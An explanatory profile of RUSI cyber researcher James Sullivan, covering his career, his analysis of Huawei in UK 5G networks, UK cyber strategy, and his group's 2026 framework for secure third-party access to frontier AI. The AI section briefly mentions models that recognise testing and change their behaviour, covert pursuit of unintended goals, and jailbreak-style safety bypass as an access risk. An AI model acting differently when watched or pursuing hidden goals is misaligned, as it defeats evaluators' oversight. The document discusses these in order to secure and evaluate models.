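# James Sullivan, director of cyber and technology research at RUSI: career, research and public positions

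## Who is James Sullivan, and how did he come to lead RUSI's cyber research?

James Sullivan is a cyber security researcher who founded and directs the Cyber and Tech group at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. Before founding the group, he worked as an intelligence analyst at the National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious and organised crime in the UK, and then in the cyber risk division of Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm. At RUSI he has written, mostly with co-authors, about the UK's national cyber strategy, the Chinese supplier Huawei's role in British 5G networks, cyber insurance, and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. His group now runs a taskforce on outside access to the most advanced AI models.

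There is little public information about his life. RUSI's biography of him, *James Sullivan*, has three short paragraphs and no dates. His education is unknown. Neither that biography nor the author notes in his 2021 and 2023 insurance papers mention a degree, although the 2023 notes list the degrees of several co-authors.

Two other men named James Sullivan work close enough to his field to cause confusion. One is a doctoral candidate at King's College London with an interest in security, who heads Asia Pacific equity research at J.P. Morgan. The degrees listed on his King's page, *James Sullivan* (Harvard's Extension School, Duke, Marist), are not the RUSI director's. The other, an American official with a conference speaker page also titled *James Sullivan*, became Defense Intelligence Officer for Cyber at the US Defense Intelligence Agency in December 2019.

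### RUSI and the agencies around it

RUSI dates from 1831 and calls itself the world's oldest defence and security think tank. It is a registered charity based in Whitehall, among the government ministries, but it is not part of government. Its income comes from members, research, publications and conferences. More than 200 organisations are partners through its membership schemes, including the British arms company BAE Systems and Deloitte UK, Sullivan's former employer.

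Two public agencies recur in Sullivan's career, the NCA and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCA pursues criminals, and *James Babbage*, its profile of its Director General for Threats, lists a National Cyber Crime Unit among his responsibilities. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and RUSI's *Dr Ian Levy* describes it as the single government agency responsible for improving cyber security across the country. Ciaran Martin set it up in 2016 and ran it for its first four years, according to RUSI's *Professor Ciaran Martin CB*. Ian Levy was its founding technical director, and both men are now fellows of Sullivan's group.

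A research group at a think tank depends largely on individual projects, and RUSI's work on cyber insurance shows the usual course of one. The NCSC and the Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security funded *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021). Over twelve months the researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed people in insurance, government and business, and held workshops. Outside reviewers read the draft, and people from government and industry commented on the recommendations. RUSI then published the paper with thirteen recommendations, many addressed to a particular ministry, regulator or part of the industry.

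Invited expert roundtables with officials, law enforcement, academics and companies contributed to a 2019 paper on national cyber strategy, according to the trade body techUK's *RUSI Research on 'The UK Cyber Strategy'*. Some of the work also takes place in public before Parliament. Pia Hüsch, one of Sullivan's researchers, appears as a witness on science diplomacy in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

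The method brings researchers close to the people they write about. The NCSC partly funded both the 2021 insurance paper and its 2023 follow-up, *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, and both contain recommendations for the NCSC. MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues still criticised the government in the 2023 paper, calling its position on ransom payments "black-and-white" and saying it had left a vacuum of advice on how to handle them.

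RUSI also states in its papers that the views are the authors' own and not the institute's, but newspapers do not always make this distinction. When Sullivan supported a limited role for Huawei in January 2020, The Telegraph attributed the position to the think tank as a whole in its headline, which is preserved in RUSI's *Huawei's restricted access to 5G network backed by top defence think tank* (2020).

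### From the NCA to RUSI

RUSI describes Sullivan's job at the NCA as evaluating high-profile international cybercrime investigations. According to the 2023 author notes, he specialised in cybercrime threats. Neither source names a case. He cannot have started there before October 2013, when the NCA opened.

At Deloitte his focus moved from criminals to their potential victims. He analysed the threats organisations faced and advised on defensive measures and risk management. Risk management, whose vocabulary he has used ever since, assumes that nobody can remove every digital risk, and involves deciding which to reduce, which to transfer to someone else and which to accept.

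The year he joined RUSI is not public, but he was there by 9 July 2018, when BAE Systems (2018) announced an industry initiative and listed him, as "James Sulivan at RUSI", among its founding members. ITPro's *BAE Systems, Vodafone and others join forces to create security intelligence network* gave his title as Cyber Programme Lead. If he went straight from one employer to the next, he spent less than five years at the NCA and Deloitte combined.

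Sullivan's background shows in *Russian Cyber Operations*, an early commentary he wrote for RUSI. It is undated, but he writes that Britain had attributed a string of cyber attacks to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, the previous month, which points to November 2018. He analyses the GRU's methods much as a crime analyst would. The Bad Rabbit malware, which disrupted the Kyiv underground and Odesa airport, spread through fake Adobe Flash Player updates, a trick that ordinary criminals use. Another tool, Zebrocy, arrived mainly in phishing emails with malicious Microsoft Office documents.

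Sullivan argued that the resemblance helps states because an attack that looks criminal is easier to deny. He expected the GRU to hand more of this work to actual criminals, and asked how police and security services should divide the investigations. His advice on defence drew on his experience at Deloitte. He wrote that defenders have to do the same things whoever the attacker is, and that basic steps such as updating routers and changing their passwords would deal with most of the risk.

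The date Sullivan founded the group is less certain than RUSI's biography suggests. BAE Systems (2019) announced in September of that year that its cyber division would work with a "newly formed" cyber security research programme at RUSI, planned to last three years. But Sullivan had held the title of Cyber Programme Lead since at least the summer before. He was probably already running a smaller effort that gained partners and a fixed term with the 2019 launch. BAE was to supply "expertise and capacity". The programme was to study questions that RUSI's adviser Conrad Prince thought had received too little public debate, including how government and companies should share responsibility for national cyber security and what role offensive cyber operations should have in a democracy.

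In 2019, when he and Prince published *The UK Cyber Strategy*, Sullivan was a Research Fellow who led RUSI's cyber security research programme. He was still a Research Fellow in early 2020, according to RUSI's *5G Cyber Security*. His listed interests then included online extremism and disinformation campaigns, a wider range than his later output covers. By December 2020 he was Head of Cyber Research, according to *Dr Jason Nurse research explores cyber security incentives* (2020), a notice from KirCCS, the University of Kent's cyber security centre. The Irish Times called him director of cyber research in an interview on 17 May 2021, excerpted in RUSI's *HSE cyberattackers tough to identify and even harder to catch* (2021). KirCCS used the same title six weeks later in *Cyber insurance struggling to counter threat of crime online* (2021). He had his present title, Director of Cyber and Tech,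 by October 2025, when he reposted a notice for a podcast interview with Gavin Esler (Sullivan, 2025).

### The group and its people

In late 2026, RUSI's staff list has eleven people in the Cyber and Tech group: Sullivan, two programme managers, seven junior or senior research fellows and one research analyst. The group's page, *Cyber and Tech*, lists another thirty-five fellows who have posts elsewhere and lend their expertise, including academics and Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ.

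An older version of that page, dating from 2023 at the earliest, when the group was still called Cyber, listed nineteen fellows. The staff has grown little since then, so most of the expansion has been in the network. The group's work has also changed focus. All four programmes on the older page had "cyber" in their names, and the institute's work on disruptive technologies, including AI, appeared below them as a related programme. Disruptive technologies are now one of the group's four core areas, alongside cyber strategy and statecraft, cyber threats and resilience, and cloud technology for national security and defence.

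The group's UK Cyber Effects Network brings together people who study or practise offensive cyber operations, and has a conference planned for 2 and 3 March 2027. Its Global South Cyber Attribution Taskforce examines why developing countries do or do not call out malicious cyber activity. The Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce, which covers the security risks of giving third parties access to leading AI models, was added to RUSI's *Cyber and Tech* between the summer and autumn 2026 versions. The summer version also listed a Global Partnership for Responsible Cyber Behaviour, a project to map what different countries understand by responsible conduct in cyberspace.

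Sullivan seldom publishes alone, and a few collaborators come up again and again.

Conrad Prince, Sullivan's co-author on national strategy, is the group's senior cyber adviser and its most experienced insider. He was Director General for Operations and deputy director of GCHQ from 2008 to 2015, where he oversaw the development of Britain's offensive cyber capability, according to RUSI's *Conrad Prince CB*. He later served as the government's Cyber Security Ambassador. When he and Sullivan write about how Whitehall should organise itself, the first-hand knowledge of senior government presumably comes from Prince.

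Rebecca Lucas was a research analyst at RUSI when she and Sullivan wrote their 2020 paper on 5G. She had left by June 2021, but that month's paper on insurance thanks her for the literature review and data collection behind much of it.

Jamie MacColl is the first author of both insurance papers. Before joining RUSI, he analysed cyber threats at the company Orpheus Cyber, according to RUSI's page *Jamie MacColl*. He was a Research Analyst in 2021 and is now a Senior Research Fellow. Sullivan is the third of three authors on the 2021 paper and the second of seven on the 2023 paper, so it would be a mistake to treat either as his personal statement.

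Jason Nurse, a cyber security academic at the University of Kent, is an Associate Fellow and not on RUSI's staff. He and Sullivan wrote a short first paper on insurance in 2020, and MacColl joined them for the longer ones that followed. Gareth Mott was also at Kent, as a lecturer, when he worked on the 2023 paper, and has since become a Research Fellow in the group. His doctorate was on the spectre of cyberterrorism, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gareth Mott*.

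Pia Hüsch, who was a parliamentary witness in 2025, leads the research on disruptive technologies and also covers AI policy. She wrote her doctorate at Glasgow on offensive cyber operations in international law, according to 38 North's *Pia Hüsch*. The older version of the group's page listed Louise Marie Hurel as a Research Fellow, and she is now a Senior Research Fellow, like MacColl.

### Work outside the institute

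Sullivan's best-documented outside role, and the one that first placed him at RUSI, was with The Intelligence Network. BAE Systems launched the network in July 2018 with Vodafone and the cyber security start-up programme CyLon to get companies and specialists to act together against cybercrime. Sullivan, Andrzej Kawalec of Vodafone and Jonathan Luff of CyLon contributed to its founding report. The network's manifesto set goals for 2025: technology would be secure by default, security would become an affordable utility, and firms would manage cyber risk through the same corporate structures as health and safety.

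That last goal is close to what Sullivan had been advising clients on at Deloitte. In a comment RUSI published about the network, he said individuals should also recognise their part in improving security and not leave the protection of their data to others.

A ten-member steering committee that included Sullivan took charge of BAE's The Intelligence Network at the end of August 2018; Forrester (2018) dates the first press report to the 29th. SC Media's *BAE's The Intelligence Network names first members* described the network as an industry forum that would also lobby the government for better laws. Sullivan was the only committee member from a think tank. The others included two people from BAE and people from Microsoft, ITV, the commodity trader Trafigura and the employers' body CBI. Sullivan was still on the committee when it turned to online fraud, according to the later member list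 in BAE Systems' *The Intelligence Network calls for industry to join together*.

In these years BAE was both a partner in his research programme and the founder of a lobbying group he helped to steer. BAE described the two as complementary. Nothing suggests that the company shaped his conclusions, but the connection is relevant to anyone reading his early work.

His work with governments is less well documented. RUSI says he has spoken at the G7, the United Nations and the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a coalition of governments against ransomware, and has taken part in several bilateral cyber initiatives. The 2023 author notes describe his G7 contribution as private briefings on aspects of the cyber threat. These accounts give no dates or texts, so what he told the officials is unknown.

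Sullivan also shares the same material publicly through the press. He told The Irish Times in 2021 that ransomware gangs keep office hours and have team leaders, coders and money launderers. In March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he told Sky News that cyber attacks there had long served to wear down public trust in the state while staying limited enough for Moscow to deny them. RUSI's *Ukraine invasion* (2022) includes these comments.

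## What did Sullivan argue about UK cyber strategy and Huawei?

Sullivan argued in 2019 and 2020 that Britain could safely let Huawei supply the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks, and that the dispute over the company was drawing attention away from bigger questions about cyber security. He made the point about attention first, in a briefing paper he wrote with Conrad Prince, a former GCHQ official who advises his group.

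### The 2019 strategy paper

In *The UK Cyber Strategy*, Sullivan and Prince drew on their expert roundtables to argue that ministers should start work on a successor to the National Cyber Security Strategy of 2016–2021. The paper appeared halfway through that strategy, as a government spending review approached. Prince later wrote in RUSI's *Five Principles for the Next UK Cyber Strategy* that the 2016–2021 strategy was a rare example of a funded national cyber plan (£1.9 billion).

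According to techUK, Prince and Sullivan counted the creation of the NCSC as a key success and thought Britain was still a leading cyber nation, but one making slow progress in areas such as skills. The government had admitted that it had made less progress in raising security standards than it had hoped. Prince and Sullivan suggested that regulation might be the answer, and looked for lessons in two sets of EU rules, the GDPR on personal data and the NIS rules on essential services. techUK concluded that the next strategy would have less money and require more of business.

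Prince and Sullivan put four questions to government. What should companies and the rest of society do about cyber security, and what would motivate them to do it? How should the UK handle the security problems of globalised technology? After 2021, how far should cyber security become ordinary business for every department, instead of a Cabinet Office programme with ring-fenced money? What should Britain's international approach be after Brexit?

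The second question was accompanied by a complaint that the Huawei debate had reduced a wide issue to one country, one company and one technology. Prince developed this complaint in a solo commentary for RUSI, *There's More to Cyber Than Huawei*, written during the Conservative leadership contest of summer 2019. He pointed out that energy, health, aviation and manufacturing all use digital products with some Chinese element, and asked whether it was realistic to ban them all. Sullivan's commentary on Huawei, about six months later, repeats several of Prince's sentences almost word for word, so part of the case that follows is as much Prince's as Sullivan's.

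### Core and edge

Most of the technical argument over Huawei concerned the edge and the core of a mobile network. The edge consists of the masts, antennae and base stations that exchange signals with phones. The core is the software and hardware that control the network and process sensitive data. When someone opens a web page on a phone, a mast receives the request and passes it through a security gateway to the core, which forwards it to the internet and returns the page by the same route.

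In January 2020 the UK government planned to keep Huawei out of the network's core but let it supply the edge, such as the masts. The plan depended on the core and edge staying separate, and Sullivan accepted that condition. If they merged, an attacker who got in anywhere could in theory move freely into more sensitive parts of the network, and restricting Huawei to the edge would achieve very little.

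5G might merge the core and edge of the network, because the very short delays it promises require some computing to happen closer to the user. Several witnesses told the House of Commons Defence Committee, for its report *The Security of 5G* (2020), that the old division between a "smart" core and a "dumb" edge no longer held. Ian Levy of the NCSC agreed that 5G spreads sensitive functions more widely, but said engineers could still group and isolate them. According to WITA's *UK, Huawei and 5G*, an explainer on the website of a Washington trade association, a 5G network needs only two or three more main data centres than a 3G or 4G network.

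### The case for a restricted role

Sullivan set out his position in the RUSI commentary *Huawei, Not All the Way*, just before the government announced its Huawei decision on 28 January 2020. He and Rebecca Lucas made the same case at greater length in *5G Cyber Security* later that year.

Sullivan's premise was that no equipment or supplier is completely trustworthy. A 5G network has weaknesses whether or not Huawei helps to build it, because its supply chain is complicated and few companies make the parts. In written evidence to the Defence Committee, he also cited human error and the large number of defects in software that runs to millions of lines of code. Every network therefore carries some risk, and a government can only decide how much to accept.

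Sullivan argued that how much risk a country should accept depends on its circumstances: where the equipment will be installed, how experienced the country is in cyber security, which suppliers are available and what they charge. Britain had unusual experience with Huawei through its Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which had access to the company's full product information, including source code. But in 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that Huawei had made "no material progress" on faults found the year before, and offered only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risk.

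Sullivan's next and most important premise was that core and edge remain distinct in 5G. He wrote that a broken antenna usually affects only a small area. He saw 5G as an evolution of 4G, so he thought the methods that had contained faults in older networks would still work. In RFI's *France weighs the odds between the promise of billions and Huawei’s risks*, he rejected the idea that 5G was suddenly "the Wild West", where earlier engineering practices no longer applied.

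He also doubted that a ban would improve security much. Russia supplies no parts to British telecoms networks and has still attacked them successfully. Huawei's engineering was poor, but nobody had produced clear evidence that the company was deliberately installing back doors, hidden ways into its equipment. A ban might even make security worse, because removing one of the three big suppliers would leave operators more dependent on the other two. Sullivan told the Defence Committee that suppliers often reuse code, so one bad line can make several of a company's products fail, whereas equipment from different companies is very unlikely to fail in the same way.

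From these premises Sullivan concluded that a restricted role for Huawei was sound "from a purely technical perspective". He thought that banning a supplier for political, economic or human rights reasons could also be entirely legitimate, provided the government stated those reasons openly. If it presented a political choice as a technical one, it would confuse the debate and undermine its own experts.

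The restricted role also came with safeguards. RUSI's summary of the paper with Lucas names the first four below, and Sullivan's evidence to the Defence Committee explains the fifth:

- resilient network architecture, with back-ups and no single point whose failure stops everything;
- access management, meaning control over who can reach which parts of the network;
- testing and monitoring of equipment;
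- cyber security standards;
- several suppliers, so that one company's fault does not spread everywhere.

Sullivan and Lucas also looked beyond 5G, recommending that states quickly identify the technologies in which they need more suppliers or a domestic industry, and draw up an industrial strategy to fill the gaps. This partly answered the question about globalised technology that Sullivan and Prince had left open in 2019.

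Sullivan's team submitted evidence for this argument to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's inquiry into 5G and national security, *Ensuring access to ‘safe’ technology*, and the Defence Committee repeatedly cited his own submission. Some MPs already leaned towards his view. ISPreview's *Cross-Party Security Committee to Probe UK 5G Mobile Networks* (2019) reports that when the joint committee opened its inquiry in July 2019, the chair of the Commons Science and Technology Committee had just told ministers he had found no evidence that excluding Huawei completely would be a proportionate response on technical grounds.

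### The case against Huawei

One of the bluntest opponents was also at RUSI. Charles Parton, a senior associate fellow who had spent 22 years of his diplomatic career on China, published his paper a day after the NCSC said it could contain the risk from Huawei, as Radio Free Asia's *U.K. Would be 'Irresponsible' to Allow Huawei to Bid For 5G* noted. Parton (2019), in *China–UK Relations*, called Huawei's participation "at best naive, at worst irresponsible" and gave four reasons:

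- China has a long record of using cyber attacks to gather information, and a great deal besides phone calls will depend on 5G.
- Hiding a back door is far easier than finding one, and the attackers have more resources than the British evaluation centre.
- Huawei's Chinese staff cannot refuse a request from their government, whatever the company's legal status.
- The US, Australia and New Zealand were moving to exclude Huawei, and might cooperate less with Britain on intelligence if it did not follow.

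The second reason weakens Sullivan's argument, because if back doors are that hard to find, the lack of clear evidence for them proves little. His better argument was that a compromised antenna does limited damage even if nobody notices it. But that depends almost entirely on the separation of core and edge, which experts disagreed about. Senator Tom Cotton told the Defence Committee that technical experts in the US, Australia and Japan rejected the British position. A computer scientist at York sided with Sullivan, as did Huawei and BT, but Huawei had an obvious interest in the answer, and so did BT as a large Huawei customer.

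Another objection was practical, since suppliers need access throughout a 5G network to maintain their equipment. Defense.info's *5G Systems and Strategic Choices* argued that this access makes breaking in effortless for any intelligence agency that can compel the supplier to help. Access management is meant to deal with this risk, but it is less clear whether it would stop a determined state. Government experts admitted privately to the Defence Committee that some attacks might go undetected.

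Parton also argued that China might never need to attack, because the fear that it could might be enough to influence British decisions. No network design can address that concern. He still accepted some Chinese involvement in infrastructure, including a stake in the Hinkley Point nuclear plant, and suggested limiting Chinese companies to projects supplying no more than 10–15% of Britain's power. Sullivan favoured the same kind of risk management, but the two disagreed about whether telecoms could be handled in this way.

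The United States threatened to stop sharing intelligence with countries that used Huawei in 5G. Sullivan called this a bold threat in his commentary, but he expected the dispute to pass. "I think this storm will blow over," he said in Voice of America's *US Warns Information-Sharing at Risk as Britain Approves Huawei 5G Rollout* (2020), published three days after the British decision.

### The reversal of July 2020

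The dispute over Huawei continued. The January decision had barred the company from the network's core and from sensitive sites, and capped its share of the edge at 35%. Conservative backbenchers tried to overturn it in March and failed, according to Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure*. On 15 May the US restricted Huawei's use of American technology to design and make chips. Nine days later the British government announced a new review, and on 14 July it reversed its decision. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

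The official reason was the sanctions. The three leading makers of chip design software all had ties to the US, so Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain with parts the NCSC did not know or trust. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer guarantee the security of Huawei's equipment in future, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told MPs that the January and July decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

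Others saw political reasons for the decision. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, reported for Fortune that the government had given in to the US and to its own MPs. The Defence Committee concluded more cautiously that both geopolitical and technical factors had shaped the policy. The technical reason was real, but it explains the ban on new purchases better than the removal of Huawei equipment built before the sanctions, even though old equipment needs spare parts and updates. By Sullivan's own standard, ministers should have said plainly how much of the decision was political.

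The July decision did not contradict Sullivan's premise that no supplier is fully trustworthy, or dispute the separation of core and edge. He had also emphasised national circumstances, including the availability of suppliers, which left room for a change of course. The NCSC's criteria for a high-risk supplier, which Sullivan had set out for the Defence Committee, included the supplier's resilience, and the NCSC had warned in January that American restrictions might affect Huawei's reliability.

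Sullivan had distinguished politics from technical risk, treating American pressure as a political matter that the UK government could weigh separately from the engineering. Washington undermined that distinction when it cut Huawei off from US chip technology. This turned the pressure into an engineering problem, and the NCSC changed its advice.

His warning about relying on fewer suppliers has held up better. In 2021 the Commons Science and Technology Committee found that the UK depended on just two 5G equipment vendors, which created risks to resilience and security, Wired-Gov reported. The government also gave fixed broadband operators longer to move away from Huawei so that they would not end up with a single supplier.

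Removing Huawei equipment became a legal requirement in October 2022, when the UK government issued notices to operators. In *Huawei legal notices issued*, the government kept the 2027 deadline and urged operators, wherever possible, to clear Huawei from their cores by January 2023 and get below the 35% cap by July 2023. As of December 2026, the final deadline is about a year away.

### UK strategy since Huawei

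The group's work on national strategy has since centred on the first question in the 2019 paper, how to get companies to protect themselves. Sullivan has left most of the writing to colleagues. Prince's *Five Principles*, from 2020, called for stronger regulation but said that government intervention was to some extent reaching its limits. Five years later, two of Sullivan's researchers wanted considerably more government intervention.

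Joseph Jarnecki and Jamie MacColl wrote in RUSI's *A Crossroads for UK Cyber Strategy* (2025) that Britain still relied largely on market forces, and that this was no longer sustainable. They argued that too few organisations had a commercial or legal reason to meet even minimum standards, and that technology companies had little incentive to make secure products because their terms of use pushed the risk onto customers. Voluntary codes of practice had not changed this, and Jarnecki and MacColl saw little sign that companies would adopt them widely enough. They also complained that the 2022 National Cyber Strategy ran to 130 pages without making its priorities clear.

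By then the government was preparing a replacement, the National Cyber Action Plan, which it expected to publish in spring 2026, according to RUSI's *The next phase of UK cyber strategy*. MacColl and Jarnecki addressed their next paper, *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, to that plan. Published by RUSI in February 2026, it opens with the September 2025 cyber attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which reportedly cost the carmaker £1.9 billion and led the government to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan. Government research estimated that cyber incidents cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year.

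MacColl and Jarnecki recommended making company boards accountable for cyber risk and requiring them to report it openly. Regulators would get the resources to enforce existing rules, partly from annual fees on the organisations they regulate. MacColl and Jarnecki also wanted a joint unit to weigh the threats from hostile states and criminals against each other, so that government could divide its resources between them. They called for regular reviews of whether ministers were carrying out their strategy.

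## What have Sullivan and his group said about AI?

Sullivan appears to have said nothing in public about AI under his own name, but his group has said a good deal since late 2025, mostly about who should have access to the most advanced models and on what terms. Its main work on the subject is a May 2026 paper on how outside testers can examine these models without making them easier to steal or misuse.

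### Sullivan's own record

Sullivan's October 2025 podcast interview with Gavin Esler was about cyber attacks by states. Podmasters' episode description, *China, Russia and you*, covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea but doesn't mention AI. The extract in RUSI's *The New Cyber War Explained* (16 October 2025) doesn't mention it either. In the extract, the speaker, presumably Sullivan since he was the guest, argued that a government can call a country a cyber threat and still improve economic relations with it, saying, "I don't think we should be so binary about these things." He also wondered whether politicians had the understanding and the will to deal with cyber issues.

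RUSI's biography of him does not mention AI either, but the institute lists him among the experts for *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and National Security* and for an older programme, *Technology-enabled Threats*, which covered AI-enabled malware and deepfakes. These listings show that AI is part of his job, but not what he thinks about AI safety or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

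In RUSI's *Reuters: Anthropic's new Mythos AI model*, a commentator says that Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, seems more powerful than any earlier tool. The commentator also describes alarm in the banking sector. Nothing identifies the speaker as Sullivan, though the comment is easy to mistake for his.

### Disruptive technologies

Sullivan's clearest connection to AI research is RUSI's Disruptive Technologies programme, whose team includes him, Pia Hüsch and researchers from RUSI's military and finance groups. RUSI's *Disruptive Technologies* describes AI as the programme's "principal focus", though it also covers quantum computing, space and telecoms. The programme tries to bring together technologists and policymakers, who in RUSI's view struggle to understand each other.

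The programme spent a year studying how Britain could gain a national security advantage from disruptive technologies when the main race is between the US and China. In the resulting paper, *UK National Security Advantage from Disruptive Technologies* (October 2025), Hüsch and Buckley drew on interviews with 57 people, including members of the intelligence agencies. They found that the government's ambitions were largely undefined, with few specific priorities or uses. They thought Britain was unlikely to lead the world alone in any single technology but had strengths in its universities, quantum research and thinking on AI safety. Its weaknesses included a shortage of large technology companies and of capital for start-ups to grow.

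Hüsch and Buckley recommended protecting the existing assets, helping early successes to grow, and getting the national security community to share more with outside technologists. One of the main criticisms was of government itself, although the UK government funded the study and 30 of the 57 interviewees worked in the public sector. Sullivan's part was small. Hüsch and Buckley thank him, among others, for support and editing.

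### Why access is a problem

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers usually test them before release, but commercial pressure and familiarity with a model can lead developers to miss problems. They therefore also use third-party evaluation, in which a separate organisation tests a model's capabilities, safety or security. For example, evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research examine how much work a model can do on its own, or whether it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

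How much an evaluator can learn about an AI model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, but can't see how it works. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and may let the evaluator adjust the model through further training. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Deeper access allows better tests, but it also exposes some of the industry's most valuable secrets to more people.

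Companies often respond by restricting access, and the rules are little help to evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to provide "sufficient access", but nobody has agreed what that means.

In RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, Louise Marie Hurel reported that participants at an event Sullivan's group held in May 2026 said access through an ordinary programming interface was no longer enough to evaluate the newest models. Some models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes the results unreliable. To detect this, evaluators may need to read the model's unedited reasoning or inspect its internal states.

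### The taskforce and its paper

RUSI set up the Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce, with sponsorship from Google, to work out which risks come with each kind of access. The members named in RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* include one person from Google, one from Google DeepMind, and people from METR, the security evaluator Irregular and the auditing institute AVERI. Sullivan is not listed as a member.

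The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and 39 experts contributed through these or individual consultations. The resulting paper is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Hurel works in Sullivan's group, Elijah Glantz works in RUSI's organised crime group, and Daniel Cuthbert heads cyber security research at the bank Santander. Sullivan is not an author and is not named in the acknowledgements.

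Google had an interest in the subject because it develops frontier models and has to decide how much access to give outsiders. The evaluators had an interest in getting more access. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. Its general argument, that security worries should lead to better controls rather than blanket restrictions, does not especially favour developers.

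Hurel and colleagues limited the paper to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and to evaluators outside government. They identified seven categories of risk, and treated "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real-world harm, as a possible outcome of the others. They then listed the kinds of access an evaluator might have:

- sending prompts and reading outputs;
- reading the model's internals;
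- changing the model's internals;
- seeing its configuration, such as the standing instructions it runs under;
- seeing training data, or the data and results from earlier evaluations;
- using the tools and outside systems connected to it;
- using or inspecting the computing infrastructure it runs on.

That makes seven types, as in the body of the paper. The summary gives six, perhaps because it combines reading the internals with changing them, and the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data.

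The Access–Risk Matrix pairs each type of access with each risk and rates most pairs low, medium or high. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm and that the harm would be significantly harder to cause without it. Medium means the access helps substantially, and low means its contribution is limited or indirect. The table shows the ratings for the most basic access, sending prompts and reading outputs.

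| Risk | What happens | Rating for prompt access |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy of the model | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one | Low |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, which affects all later users | Not applicable |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the model's safety rules without altering it | High |
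| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive information | Low |
| Credential compromise | Someone obtains an evaluator's login details | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the agreed period and someone exploits it | Medium |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Someone uses the model's abilities to cause harm | Medium |

The high rating for safety bypass makes sense because people usually use prompts to get round a model's rules. Manipulation does not apply because a prompt doesn't change the model. Permission to change a model's internals gets four high ratings, including one for manipulation, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest kind of access.

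But the matrix does not isolate the risk that an evaluator adds. Once a model is on sale, any customer can send it prompts, so letting a tester do the same adds little risk. The rating matters much more for an unreleased model, or for a version with its safeguards removed.

The evidence behind the ratings is also thin, as Hurel and colleagues largely acknowledge. They relied on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion, called the ratings indicative, and warned that some of the threats were hypothetical. Few of their examples involve evaluators. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Their example of access persistence is a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to the public, which fits better under accidental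 exposure.

The matrix is also inconsistent. Hurel and colleagues write that stolen credentials and lingering access increase the danger across every type of access, yet they mark lingering access as not applicable to three of the eight rows. A developer could still use the matrix as a checklist when an evaluator asks for access, but should not treat the ratings as measurements.

The recommended controls are mostly standard cyber security measures, such as giving people only the access they need, making it expire automatically and requiring them to report incidents. Developers are responsible for the technical measures and share responsibility with evaluators for the contracts and most of the procedures. Sullivan and Lucas reasoned similarly about 5G, where they also assumed that some risk would remain and looked for ways to contain it.

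### The three proposals

Hurel and colleagues ended with three proposals for developers, evaluators and policymakers. They wanted a common vocabulary, so that two organisations discussing "grey-box access" would mean the same thing, and a clear account of what access each kind of evaluation requires. They suggested using the three levels of access that Jacob Charnock and others had proposed, but were open to alternatives.

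They also called for shared standards on how developers grant, secure, monitor and withdraw access. This would involve AI evaluators working with cyber security specialists, who have decades of experience with problems such as stolen credentials. The two sides would also agree in advance what to do if a tester discovered a dangerous capability or a security breach occurred.

The last proposal was to keep correcting the framework as evidence comes in. Companies would share information about security incidents related to access, perhaps through a body like the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which coordinates technology companies' work against terrorist content. Reviewers would use this information to update the matrix.

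In their proposals, Hurel and colleagues chose not to define "sufficient access", so a developer and an evaluator could use the same terms and still disagree about how much access a test needs. The proposals also don't name a body to settle such disputes or enforce the standards, so the developer would still decide how much access to give.

### When governments control access

A month after the paper appeared, the US government showed that it could overrule the developers too. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic cut off every customer because blocking only foreign nationals would have been difficult. Ten days earlier, the White House had published an executive order under which developers could voluntarily let the government preview certain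 models before anyone else received them. The threshold for choosing those models was classified.

Hurel responded in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. She accepted that frontier AI raises real security concerns and that government access can be legitimate, but objected that a small group was deciding who could use the models, using criteria nobody else could see. She contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access, but under published legal powers.

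She expected access rules to become more fragmented as a result. She also expected countries outside the US to turn to home-grown or Chinese models, having seen that Washington could cut them off overnight. AI companies, she thought, would find it hard to refuse the government's demands while negotiating with it one at a time. She proposed a shared, published standard, starting with minimum disclosure rules because formal standards take a long time. She conceded that this would not remove the political pressure, which the June order suggests can be great. A published standard would at least make it easier to see when a government had departed from it.

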